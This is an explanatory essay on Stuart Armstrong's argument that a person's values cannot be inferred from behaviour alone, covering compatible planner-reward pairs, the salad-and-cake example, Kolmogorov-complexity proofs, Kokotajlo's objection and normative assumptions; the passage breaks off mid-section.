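# Stuart Armstrong's argument that humans can be assigned any values whatsoever

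## How any behaviour can be made to fit any values

Stuart Armstrong argues that nobody can work out what a person values just by watching what that person does. A complete record of someone's behaviour fits any values at all until the observer assumes something about how rational the person is, and different assumptions yield different values. Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument in October 2017 in a short post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. A year later Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reposted it in a sequence of essays on value learning, the project of having an AI system infer what people value instead of programming the values in. Shah also summarised the post in *Alignment Newsletter #31* on 5 November 2018.

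The question would matter less if the aim were only to copy people. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah describes the larger aim of learning what humans care about, so that a system can pursue it more capably than they can and make the world better for them than they could. Such a system cannot take every human action as a guide, because some are mistakes, and it has to identify which. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, simplifies the task as far as he can by assuming unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he thinks, nobody knows how to work out from the table what the person wants. The usual remedy in machine learning is a more accurate model, but a perfectly accurate one leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", because it reproduces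 the mistakes too.

Christiano's lookup table is a policy, meaning a description of what an agent would do in every situation. A reward function represents what the agent values by giving a number to each action or outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In typical cases described by Kang (2026) in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, an economist tries to infer workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, or an engineer tries to infer a reward function from expert drivers' behaviour to train a self-driving car. The method can work well in narrow domains. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,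 inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that any such method has to assume some link between preferences and behaviour. Rawat and Rust begin by stating the standard assumption that people are rational, meaning that their choices over time maximise expected reward, given their beliefs. A weaker assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they make random mistakes but favour better options. Armstrong asked what an observer could still infer about preferences without knowing the link.

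### The agent with three buttons

The 2017 post begins with a simple agent, H, whose algorithm is fully specified. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and only an outside observer can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0). If the observer presses X, H switches to B(1), and another press of X switches it back. After a large number of turns, H shuts off.

Armstrong offers three reward functions that H might plausibly have.

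- R(0) grows with the number of times H presses B(0). On this reading H wants to press B(0) and X overrides it, as coercive brain surgery would.
- R(1) grows with the number of times H presses B(1). H wanted B(1) all along, and X lets it go free, like a release from annoying social obligations.
- R(2) switches between the other two. It rewards presses of B(0) as long as the count of X presses so far is even (zero included), and presses of B(1) whenever that count is odd. H always does exactly what it wants, and X switches which button gives it pleasure.

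The surgery, the obligations and the pleasure are interpretations. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to any of them, and the algorithm is all there is to know about H. But a helper standing next to X would need to know which interpretation is right. The helper should leave X alone under R(0) and press it once under R(1), while under R(2) it makes no difference whether the helper presses it.

People are more complicated than H, but Armstrong thinks they all have something like an X. Even a perfectly rational human is a physical object that can be manipulated, by brain surgery or by many milder means, so what the human does can differ from what the human wants.

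One commenter thought the right answer to the question about H's values was "None", just as a retractable pen has no values even though it leaves marks on paper until someone presses its button. Armstrong asked what something must be like for talk of rewards to apply to it. He said many human values, especially those people have not examined much, behave like H and its buttons, because they are influenced by considerations that may or may not be relevant. The commenter thought talk of rewards applies to an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the one that scores best, as a chess computer does. H does not do this, though an agent that did could press the same buttons. Armstrong replied that his own eventual solution would use this criterion. This is a concession about H, but the criterion concerns what goes on inside an agent, and two agents that differ inside may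 still behave identically.

Another reader thought even a thermostat was richer than H and proposed chess programs with unusual preferences, such as one that tries to keep its bishops. Armstrong answered that H was an example, not a proof, and that the chess program illustrated his point. Its goal might be to keep its bishops, or its goal might be to win and a programming error makes it overrate them. The chess program is a better example than H, since hardly anyone doubts that it has a goal.

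### Planners and compatible pairs

To treat the human case, Armstrong separates what a person wants from how the person goes about getting it. The second component is the planner, p, a map from reward functions to policies: feed it a reward function and it returns what a person with that reward would do. All of the person's skill and forgetfulness goes into the planner, and so does bias, meaning any systematic departure of behaviour from what would best serve the reward. Write π for the policy the person actually follows. A planner p and a reward function R form a compatible pair if

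p(R) = π,

in other words, if someone with that reward and that way of planning would do exactly what this person does in every situation. The post lists five such pairs. Subscripts keep their rewards apart from H's.

- **The intended pair (p₀, R₀)** is the one that people would accept as a fair account of the person's values and mistakes. It reproduces π by stipulation. What makes an account fair is, Armstrong says, a big question.
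- **The rational pair (p₁, R₁)** has a fully rational planner. R₁ gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does next, after any given history, and 0 to every alternative. The only way to collect all of that reward is to act as the person acts.
- **The anti-rational pair (p₂, R₂)** flips both signs: R₂ = −R₁ and p₂ = −p₁, where −p is the planner that reverses a reward before acting on it, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two reversals cancel, and p₂(R₂) = p₁(R₁) = π. This person hates everything she does and is flawless at doing it anyway.
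- **The indifferent pair (p₃, R₃)** has a planner that returns π for every reward function, and a reward that is constant, say zero. This person wants nothing in particular and has fixed habits.
- **The reversed pair (p₄, R₄)** does to the intended pair what the anti-rational pair does to the rational one: R₄ = −R₀ and p₄ = −p₀. Again the signs cancel.

The rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs are degenerate. They fit trivially, and the same constructions would fit H or the pen.

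In the comments on a second copy of the post, a reader asked how many compatible pairs there could be, since a finite list would at least tell us something. The reply was that the planner in the indifferent pair works with any reward function, not only a constant one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper by Mindermann and Armstrong for the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference, proves that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof uses the planner that ignores its input and returns π. The choice of planner is nearly as unrestricted, because any planner that can produce π will produce it for some reward function.

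Nothing in π rules out that people plan by ignoring what they want. Nobody seriously believes they do, and such a short proof can look like a trick, but that disbelief comes from the observer's own view about planners.

### Salad and cake

Suppose a person faces only two choices in her life, both between salad and cake. On Monday she picks salad, and on Friday night she picks cake. Most people would guess that she prefers salad but gives in at the end of the week. On that reading, the intended reward is 1 for salad and 0 for cake, and the intended planner picks the higher-reward option except on Friday nights, when it picks the lower-reward one.

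| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What a perfect optimiser of the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (p₀, R₀) | Salad 1, cake 0 | Picks the best option, but the worst on Friday nights | Salad both days |
| Rational (p₁, R₁) | Monday: salad 1, cake 0. Friday: salad 0, cake 1 | Always picks the best option | Salad, then cake |
| Anti-rational (p₂, R₂) | Monday: salad −1, cake 0. Friday: salad 0, cake −1 | Always picks the worst option | Cake, then salad |
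| Indifferent (p₃, R₃) | 0 for everything | Picks salad on Monday and cake on Friday, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Reversed (p₄, R₄) | Salad −1, cake 0 | Picks the worst option, but the best on Friday nights | Cake both days |

The reversed pair is the least obvious, but it produces exactly the same behaviour as the intended pair. On Monday its planner picks the worst option, which is salad, valued at −1. On Friday night it picks the best option, which is cake.

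The five rows predict her behaviour equally well. They differ when someone discards the planner and optimises only the reward, as a system meant to outdo her would, and Shah highlights this step in his summary. Two days and two dishes allow four menus. Each is the best possible menu under one of the rewards in the table, and the indifferent pair allows all four. If soup, which she never eats, is also available, a reward of 1 for soup and 0 for everything else fits her record too, given a planner that ignores rewards. A machine optimising that reward would serve her soup on both days.

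A cautious system can hedge only up to a point. Mindermann and Armstrong draw on a theorem about corrupted reward signals that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer on any reward function. In the salad case, suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If the system settles on a fixed menu, she may loathe both dishes it serves (−1 each) and adore both that it withholds (1 each), which gives a regret of 4, the largest possible. Tossing a coin before each meal reduces the worst expected regret to 2, which is half the maximum and the lowest any policy can achieve.

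### Why more observation does not help

Watching her for years instead of two meals would eliminate many pairs, but some would always remain. If she orders cake on a Tuesday, that rules out an account on which she likes salad and slips only on Friday nights. But each new observation is another entry in π, and there are always pairs that match every entry. The rational pair's reward gains a 1 for the cake on Tuesday, and the indifferent planner gains a rule to order it. Whenever a pair (p, R) survives, (−p, −R) also survives, because the two predict the same action everywhere. Armstrong therefore gives the observer perfect knowledge of π from the start. The observer can then already predict everything the person will do, and learns nothing from further watching.

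Every compatible pair gives the observed behaviour the same likelihood, so the evidence doesn't change their relative odds. Only the observer's prior beliefs can favour one pair over another. Armstrong first hoped that a preference for simple explanations would do this, but then proved that it does not. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to general relativity and a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data will ever shift the odds between the two theories, which is harmless in physics because either one can be used to make predictions. The ambiguity does matter for the salad-eater, because the system has to choose a menu and the rival accounts of her would lead it to choose different ones.

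Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2020), asked Shah whether it was "literally impossible" to infer both planner and reward, since someone who succeeds perfectly by one reward function looks just like someone who fails perfectly by its opposite. Shah agreed that this is a problem unless one makes additional assumptions.

A commenter on the repost thought that one morning's behaviour ruled out the worst candidates. The commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when a stab in the gut was also possible. Under the anti-rational and reversed rewards, the commenter wanted the stab, so those rewards must be wrong. The conclusion is surely right, but the sandwich does not establish it, because both planner-reward pairs also predict the sandwich. We reject them because we already believe that people do not go around wanting to stab themselves and failing. Armstrong replied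 that ruling out any particular absurd reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information. He worried about how many others would remain, and doubted that a few obvious constraints would leave only safe ones. The commenter thought a reasonable set of test cases might eliminate enough of the dangerous ones. They did not settle the disagreement, which is about how much an observer has to assume in advance.

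This problem is different from the ambiguity that specialists in inverse reinforcement learning usually worry about, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 in the paper that founded the field. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide that older problem into two parts. The first is representational. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, changes no choice, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also include the constant reward here, since it makes every behaviour optimal. The second part is experimental, because a single environment may fail to separate two rewards that really do differ. For example, if someone always walks home by the left-hand road, which has a bakery and a park, she may like either one. An observer could find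 out which by moving the bakery to the other road.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose the environments can remove the experimental part of the ambiguity completely, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to fix the reward up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them. New environments also reduce the ambiguity for real people, but nobody can rearrange a real person's world so freely, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that ambiguity will never realistically disappear, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

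Observing an agent in more environments reduces the ambiguity about its values because these results hold the planner fixed. Amin and Singh's agent behaves optimally in every environment, so when the bakery moves and she follows it, the observer can conclude that she likes bread. Without that assumption, she might equally be avoiding the park or making the same mistake on a new road. Mindermann and Armstrong count this as a further kind of unidentifiability, which arises when agents plan badly and is not necessarily resolved by watching them in many tasks. An observer convinced that the salad-eater is rational could follow her through a hundred restaurants and only grow more certain that she loves cake on Friday nights. Assuming noisy rationality instead would not help, because random error does not explain why she eats cake every Friday.

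## Why choosing the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit all the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. An observer could apply the same rule to compatible pairs. It seems contrived to suppose that the salad-eater hates every meal she chooses, or that she longs for soup and never orders it, so preferring simpler accounts might leave only the intended pair. No-free-lunch theorems raise a similar problem by showing that, without assumptions, no learning method beats any other on average. Mindermann and Armstrong note that researchers generally get around this by assuming that simpler hypotheses are likelier.

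Armstrong measured simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object in a fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. An observer can turn this measure into a prior by halving a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit its program needs, so a hypothesis that needs 20 extra bits starts out about a million times less likely.

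In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong says he first thought that choosing the simplest explanation might help. A short sentence such as "She likes salad but gives in on Friday nights" could describe a lifetime of meals. If goals and weaknesses compress behaviour that well, the intended pair should have a shorter description than the absurd ones.

### The theorem and its proof

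The absurd pairs are short too. Armstrong proves that each of the other four pairs is either simpler than the intended pair (p₀, R₀) or differs from it in complexity by a constant that does not depend on (p₀, R₀). The proof starts with the shortest program for the intended pair and adds a few instructions to produce each of the others.

1. Feed R₀ to p₀. The program now computes the policy π.
2. For the indifferent pair, use that computation as the planner and set the reward to zero.
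3. For the rational pair, build the reward by running π to find the person's next action and rewarding only that. The planner is a short search for the highest reward.
4. For the anti-rational and reversed pairs, add two minus signs to the rational and intended pairs.

Each instruction has a fixed length, however complicated the person is. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity and c for the length of the longest set of additions, every pair on the list satisfies

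K(pᵢ, Rᵢ) ≤ K(p₀, R₀) + c.

However well the intended pair compresses someone's behaviour, programs for the degenerate pairs can use the same compression. A program for the indifferent pair, for example, can compute the policy π from the intended planner and reward, then discard both.

The three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the intended pair, and they may be much simpler. The reversed pair is at most c bits more or less complex than the intended pair, because flipping the signs again restores the original. The proof does not show that the intended pair is more complex than any of its rivals.

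The argument also leaves the size of c open, because complexity depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the single character 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. Changing languages shifts complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Their theorems therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the additions take intuitively few bits. A NeurIPS referee of an earlier draft wanted an upper bound on the constant, since the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length and "close to the simplest" means little if the constant is large. That is a fair request, though in an ordinary language each addition is only a line or two of code.

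The NeurIPS paper also strengthens the 2017 theorem, which compared the degenerate pairs only with the intended pair. It shows that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. Any compatible pair yields π in one step, so none can be much simpler than π, and the degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than π.

The reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one, so a system that prefers simpler explanations might still maximise −R₀. Doing so would give it the highest possible regret, measured by R₀.

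### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity measures the planner and reward together, so it does not matter which of them contains the complexity. Nearly all of it is in the reward for the rational and anti-rational pairs, and in the planner for the indifferent pair. Penalising only complex rewards would therefore favour the indifferent pair, and penalising only complex planners would favour the other two.

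Some people have suggested to Mindermann and Armstrong that the two halves of a pair should be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs but still allows hybrids of them. For example, the salad-eater could be rational on Mondays, with a reward of 1 for salad, and pick cake on Fridays regardless of what she wants. One can split the complexity between the two halves in any proportion by choosing where to divide the situations.

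A commenter on the 2018 repost proposed requiring a simple reward and a planner that pursues it effectively, but noticed that this rule tends to pick out simple things that people bring about on the way to their goals. In the extreme, it might imply that people want to maximise entropy.

A speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones, does not solve the problem in general, because the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as π. This holds for both measures that Mindermann and Armstrong consider, one that adds the running time to the length of the program and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. The rational planner is slower if it evaluates the reward function for every available action, because each evaluation runs the whole of π. To show that the rational and anti-rational pairs also avoid the penalty, they assume that the planner receives the source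 code of the reward function. The planner can then recognise code of the form "run π and reward the result" and run π just once. The paper only sketches this proof.

Practical machine learning uses regularisation rather than a search for the shortest program. Regularisation penalises complicated models during training, for example by keeping a neural network's weights small. Shah warns in his note to the repost that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to arbitrary forms of regularisation, though he takes it as a hint that they would fail too. That seems plausible, because a network that has learned to predict someone's actions already contains nearly everything needed for the rational pair's reward function, and there is no obvious reason why an ordinary penalty on weights would discourage using it that way. One of the NeurIPS referees was less concerned,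 pointing out that existing regularisation methods perform well enough even though they do not guarantee the true reward. That may be true when the aim is to imitate a competent demonstrator, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to correct the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Is the intended pair much more complex?

About two weeks after the first post, Armstrong argued that favouring simplicity makes the problem worse, because the degenerate pairs are probably simpler than the intended one. The indifferent pair contains a description of π and almost nothing else. The rational pair adds a brief definition of a planner that maximises reward. But the intended pair also determines how far each of the person's actions falls short of what would best serve her. It therefore contains every bias she has, so its program should be longer.

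Mindermann and Armstrong use anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgements, to show how much detail the intended pair must include. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Besides labelling this a bias, the intended pair must specify how large it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strongly it affects each individual. In the degenerate pairs, the corresponding figures are trivial because the shortfall is the same at every step. People find it easy to call someone irrational, just as they find it easy to hold a conversation, but writing a program to do either is hard.

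Armstrong returned to the point in 2021 in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy, so an observer who wants to deduce them needs information from somewhere else. A commenter doubted this, because behaviour is full of detail that talk of beliefs and preferences leaves out. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational" explains all of human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. Full rationality does explain all the behaviour, since compatible pairs have to reproduce every detail, but the claim that it is strictly simpler needed an argument. In a short talk on the subject, Armstrong says with similar confidence that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like full rationality, though the theorem shows only that they are near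 the simplest.

Mindermann and Armstrong offer evidence that the intended pair needs information beyond π. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values. So how someone divides behaviour into values and mistakes seems to depend on culture, personality and recent history. They add that thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating the two, and call this failure indicative but not a proof.

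This shows that people disagree about what the intended pair is, which makes it hard to define, but it doesn't show how long a program would have to be to describe it. One of the candidates could still have a very short description. The referee who asked about the constant also objected that the draft assumed, without justification, that a person's biases remain complex even when her policy is given. The response persuaded the referee, who raised the paper's score. In the published version, the claim that the intended pair is not close to the simplest is a conjecture.

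### Kokotajlo's objection from physics

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and safety researcher, objected to this second step. He thought the argument proved too much, because it would work just as well against Occam's razor in physics. A physicist explains the history of the universe, E, as the result of laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This split has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that E happens, or they could be the whole of E, with laws that do nothing. Both versions are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, for the same reason as before. Likewise, the true laws are complicated, they settle matters that the history leaves open, and physicists have searched for them for a long time without finishing. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature.

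Kokotajlo proposed that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. If so, the shortest program for π works by running p₀ on R₀. Every degenerate pair has to contain π, so its shortest program contains the intended pair plus some extra code, and a search through programs in order of length reaches the intended pair first. This hypothesis is consistent with Armstrong's proof. It also exposes a gap in the information argument, because a rule can determine more than the data it explains and still be the shortest way to write the data down. For example, "Start at 1 and keep doubling" is much shorter than a list of the first thousand powers of two, and it also determines the next power.

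Armstrong agreed that the first step "has much stronger formal support" than the second, but he did not accept the comparison with physics. He said that physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding π, and that dividing π into preferences and rationality is a separate task. With unlimited reasoning power and infinite data, physicists could finish their work, but someone looking for preferences would still have to choose how to divide π.

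Kokotajlo answered that physicists need their division too. Even with a complete record of events, they would want to know what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. The law that E happens regardless absurdly implies that nothing would have changed.

Another commenter gave a reply that seems better. The laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next, so a single history shows the same laws acting on a vast number of inputs, which helps to locate the boundary between laws and conditions. A planner turns a whole reward function into a policy, and each person supplies only one example. A person's behaviour therefore never shows the same planner acting on a different reward, so it cannot be used to test where the planner ends and the reward begins.

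To defend the second step, Armstrong compared the pairs to two files, each compressed as far as possible. The first file unpacks into a picture, which stands for the policy, and perhaps a small blank picture. The second unpacks into the same policy picture and a large, intricate one, which stands for the facts about bias. If the intricate picture is at least partly independent of the policy picture, the second file has to be bigger.

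Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumed its conclusion. Under his hypothesis, the facts about bias depend on the policy, because the shortest description of the policy already contains the planner and reward that determine those facts. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to construct the biases from the policy. But he said the claim needed support, and he took the lack of any known construction as evidence against it.

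He also estimated how much information is missing. Suppose n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that generates both the policy and the biases. An observer who knows the policy then needs about log₂(n) more bits to identify that shortest program. With eight candidates, that would be three bits. If the program is much longer than the policy requires, n is enormous. This makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because nobody knows n.

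The failure to find a construction is weaker evidence than Armstrong suggests. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, one construction is simple to state: find the shortest program for π and read off its two parts. Nobody has tried this on a person, and no general procedure can find shortest programs, so centuries of failure by philosophers and economists are little evidence that it wouldn't work.

Still, the hypothesis is probably false, and Kokotajlo said he did not believe it himself. He expected the simplest account of a human brain to have many components that did not automatically divide into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components a machine should serve and which it should improve on. Another participant would have been astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. If behaviour comes from something messier, the shortest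 program for it need not include values at all, and they have to be added to get the intended planner-reward pair. This makes Armstrong's second step plausible, but the reasons depend on how brains work and do not follow from any theorem about program length.

### Identical predictions, opposite actions

Armstrong's point about the reversed pair does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Even if the intended pair is the simplest of all, (−p₀, −R₀) is only a few bits more complex, and Armstrong took this to show that Occam's razor cannot distinguish between them. Kokotajlo objected that one can invert two parts of any theory so that the changes cancel. Since the razor works in other fields, he thought the argument had to be flawed. Armstrong concluded instead that this field is different, because the razor works elsewhere and fails here.

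The reversed pair may not be longer than the original, so a strict search for the shortest program may not reject it, though Kokotajlo is right that one extra bit would be enough to rule it out. "She likes salad and picks the best option, except on Friday nights" is no shorter than "she hates salad and picks the worst option, except on Friday nights". If program length is the only criterion, the choice between them could depend on whether the programming language has a shorter name for "largest" or "smallest". Suppose a system considers only these two accounts, with probability w for R₀ and 1 − w for −R₀. The average of the two rewards is (2w − 1)R₀. If w is slightly above one half, the system serves her preferences as well as it can, and if w is slightly below, it works against them as much as it can.

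Two physical theories that always make the same predictions cause no practical problem. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around. Occam's razor counts against the angels, but an engineer who believed in them would calculate the same orbits. The razor is useful in physics when two theories fit the data so far but may make different predictions later. Compatible pairs never differ in their predictions, yet they call for different actions.

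A commenter on that post gave an example in which both accounts treat people as irrational. In one, a man drinks coffee every morning but doesn't really want it, and would be glad of help to cut down. In the other, people want heroin but avoid it by mistake, since anyone who tried it would be happy and act as if they wanted more. With a suitable theory of people's mistakes, either account can match everything they do. A machine that accepted the first account would help the man give up coffee, while one that accepted the second would bring him heroin.

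## What has to be added to behaviour

In everyday life people have little trouble choosing between such accounts. They constantly judge each other's values and mistakes, and mostly agree. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong raises this as an objection to his own argument. One person watches another, works out what she wants, hears her confirm it, and then uses the estimate to predict what she will do next. The observer seems to have inferred preferences from behaviour, which Armstrong's proof rules out.

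His explanation is that the observer adds something. Humans have mental machinery for estimating what other people want, and because they all inherited roughly the same machinery, it gives similar answers in different heads. Suppose Ann and Ben watch Kay going about her ordinary life. Write E for each person's machinery, h for Kay's behaviour as others see it, and h* for her life as she knows it from the inside, private deliberations included. Then

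E(Ann, h) ≈ E(Ben, h) ≈ E(Kay, h*).

Further machinery turns these estimates into predictions, and since the two evolved together, the predictions are often good.

This is a sketch, not a tested theory of the brain, but the argument depends on very little of it. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that the impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines. If Ann and Ben infer the same values from Kay's behaviour, they must share prior beliefs beyond a preference for simplicity, and they cannot have learned those beliefs by watching Kay.

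### Normative assumptions

Armstrong defines these extra beliefs in his 2017 post *Normative assumptions*. If two pairs, (p, R) and (p′, R′), satisfy p(R) = p′(R′), a normative assumption is a belief that favours one pair over the other and that observation cannot establish.

The added assumption can take the form of an extra update or a changed prior. Suppose the salad-eater says on Saturday morning, "I shouldn't have had that cake." On one account, she likes salad and the cake was a lapse. On another, she wanted the cake and also enjoys saying things like that on Saturdays. Both accounts predicted the remark, so ordinary updating leaves their odds unchanged. An observer who takes regret to be sincere might make an extra update, multiplying the odds by nine in favour of the first account. Alternatively, the observer could have started with a prior that gave nine times as much weight to any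 pair whose reward matches the regrets it predicts. The result is the same, but Armstrong notes that sometimes only one of the two is practical to compute.

Mindermann and Armstrong show where the assumption enters the calculation. The probability of a policy π, given a reward R, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

summed over all planners p. In their set-up each planner either turns R into π or doesn't, so the sum is just the total prior weight of the planners that do. Without P(p) it has no value at all. They connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

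Armstrong also claims that normative assumptions partly define a person's reward, rather than just helping to discover it. A faulty bathroom scale can be checked against a better one, but no further observation can show whether a person's regret is sincere, because her policy already includes everything she could be observed to do. People can only use their own judgement to decide whether the assumption gives a good definition of human reward.

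A reader objected that this assumes moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts exist independently of what people think, when a realist could give the same account. The objection has some force, because Armstrong tests his definitions by looking for cases where they get someone's wishes wrong, and a person searching for a fact would do the same. In *Is my result wrong*, he describes such disagreements as differences of emphasis. He chooses to accept an assumption because it fits our intuitions, while a realist thinks it is true because it fits them. On either view, someone building a system has to put the assumption in.

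### A sword or an iPhone

The first candidate in *Normative assumptions* is regret, in the everyday sense and not the shortfall in reward that machine learning researchers call by the same name. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword (s) or an iPhone (i). Afterwards she says either that she is happy with her gift (h) or that she is unhappy with it (~h). Her reward is

R = α R(s − i) + β R(h − ~h) + γ R(h − ~h | s) + δ R(h − ~h | i).

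The four coefficients, any of which can be negative, are weights:

- α is how much more she values the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much she likes saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever she received.
- γ is how much more she likes saying it if she received the sword.
- δ is the corresponding figure if she received the iPhone.

Suppose she says she is happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the iPhone. Saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" changes her reward by β + γ after the sword and by β + δ after the iPhone. If she is fully rational, β + γ can't be negative and β + δ can't be positive, so γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. If she is fully anti-rational and always picks the worse option, both inequalities reverse, giving γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

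α appears in neither condition. The gift was chosen at random, so her behaviour gives no information about which one she wanted, and her words are only sounds that she finds more or less rewarding to make. If we also assume that expressions of regret are accurate, her complaint about the iPhone implies that α ≥ 0.

The assumption settles which gift to buy but not whether the speaker is honest, because the anti-rational speaker still fits. If β = 0, γ = −1, δ = 1 and α is positive, she wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails every time she tries. A machine that maximised her reward would give her the sword and then help her to complain convincingly.

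Further actions help with that. If she can do something to improve her chances of getting the sword, and does it, she is acting on the preference she states. If she works to avoid the sword and then says she wanted it, she looks anti-rational. She now makes two kinds of decision, though, and she might be good at one and hopeless at the other. But a planner that is rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them takes longer to describe than one that is rational throughout, so simplicity can now help the observer choose between them, especially if the observer repeats the experiment with variations. Simplicity alone could not rule out the reversed pair, but the assumption does, because that pair would make α negative.

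Armstrong considers only rational and anti-rational planners in this example. This is another assumption, because the indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, would still fit any record of gifts and remarks.

He then qualifies this success. The remark about the gift might be private, or she might be speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed it to her, or she might be talking about a different gift. Whether her words reveal her reward depends on such details in a complicated way, so the rule for when to believe her must be complicated too, and a preference for simplicity penalises complicated rules. Without the rule, the observer has to guess which remarks reflect values and which are noise. One commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice, whose regrets would carry no information. Armstrong still thinks it useful to assume that stated regret is often correct,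 but he wants other assumptions to balance it, since a machine with no other guide might just minimise regret.

### Where a bias ends and a preference begins

In a second post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers what makes people call something a bias. Part of the answer is logic, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But logic only applies once somebody has decided which situations count as the same. Armstrong prefers cereal to curry most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks this is inconsistent, because everyone accepts that the time of day matters. People see irrationality when a choice changes for a reason that shouldn't matter, so Armstrong concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter".

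In his favourite test, anchoring, Armstrong compares the standard experiment, in which an irrelevant number influences the price a customer will pay, with a version in which the vendor first insults or compliments the customer. In a third version, the customer also knows that the encounter will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong has not run the experiment, but he would bet that insults lower the price. He classes the effect of the number as a bias, the effect of a public insult as perfectly rational, and the effect of a private insult as somewhere in between.

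*Three anchorings* makes the same comparison with chocolates. People might pay more after naming a higher number from their social security card, when the vendor is polite instead of very rude, or when the chocolates are delicious instead of disgusting. Almost everyone calls the first a bias and the third a preference. They would probably disagree about the second, since the vendor's manners don't change the chocolate, but rudeness may be a fair reason to spend less. Yet the data have the same form in all three cases, because one detail changes and the price people pay changes with it.

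Armstrong's explanation is that people tell stories about themselves and others that contain a few rich emotions, such as shame and joy, instead of many small separate wants. They dismiss an isolated preference as a quirk that someone could lose without becoming a different person. A standard anchoring experiment takes place in a calm room with meaningless numbers, so no recognised emotion can explain the price, and people conclude that it must be a bias. If there is an insult, they can explain the price by an emotion, and an audience adds social judgement. The explanation fits his cases, although he chose them himself, and he admits that it is vague and that another culture might draw the line between biases and preferences elsewhere.

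A commenter applied the same reasoning to money pumps, which are supposed to prove that certain preferences are irrational. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps she has what she started with and is three pence poorer. This is a mistake only if she doesn't enjoy the swapping, since otherwise she is buying entertainment. An observer who didn't know that people enjoy films could likewise conclude that cinemas pump money out of their regular customers. The commenter thought that an account of what people care about had to come from psychology, because the policy alone does not contain it.

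Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* that systems trained on human behaviour may treat irrationalities as values and optimise for them. Separating the two correctly also carries a risk, because a system that can identify people's irrationalities can exploit them.

### Same prices, opposite labels

In 2019 Armstrong built a small model in which an agent's internal structure determines which values to assign to it. The agent, also called H but unrelated to the one with the buttons, has two parts, a modeller and an assessor, which both receive all the input. The modeller sends what it treats as the key variables to the assessor, which returns a price for the modeller to announce.

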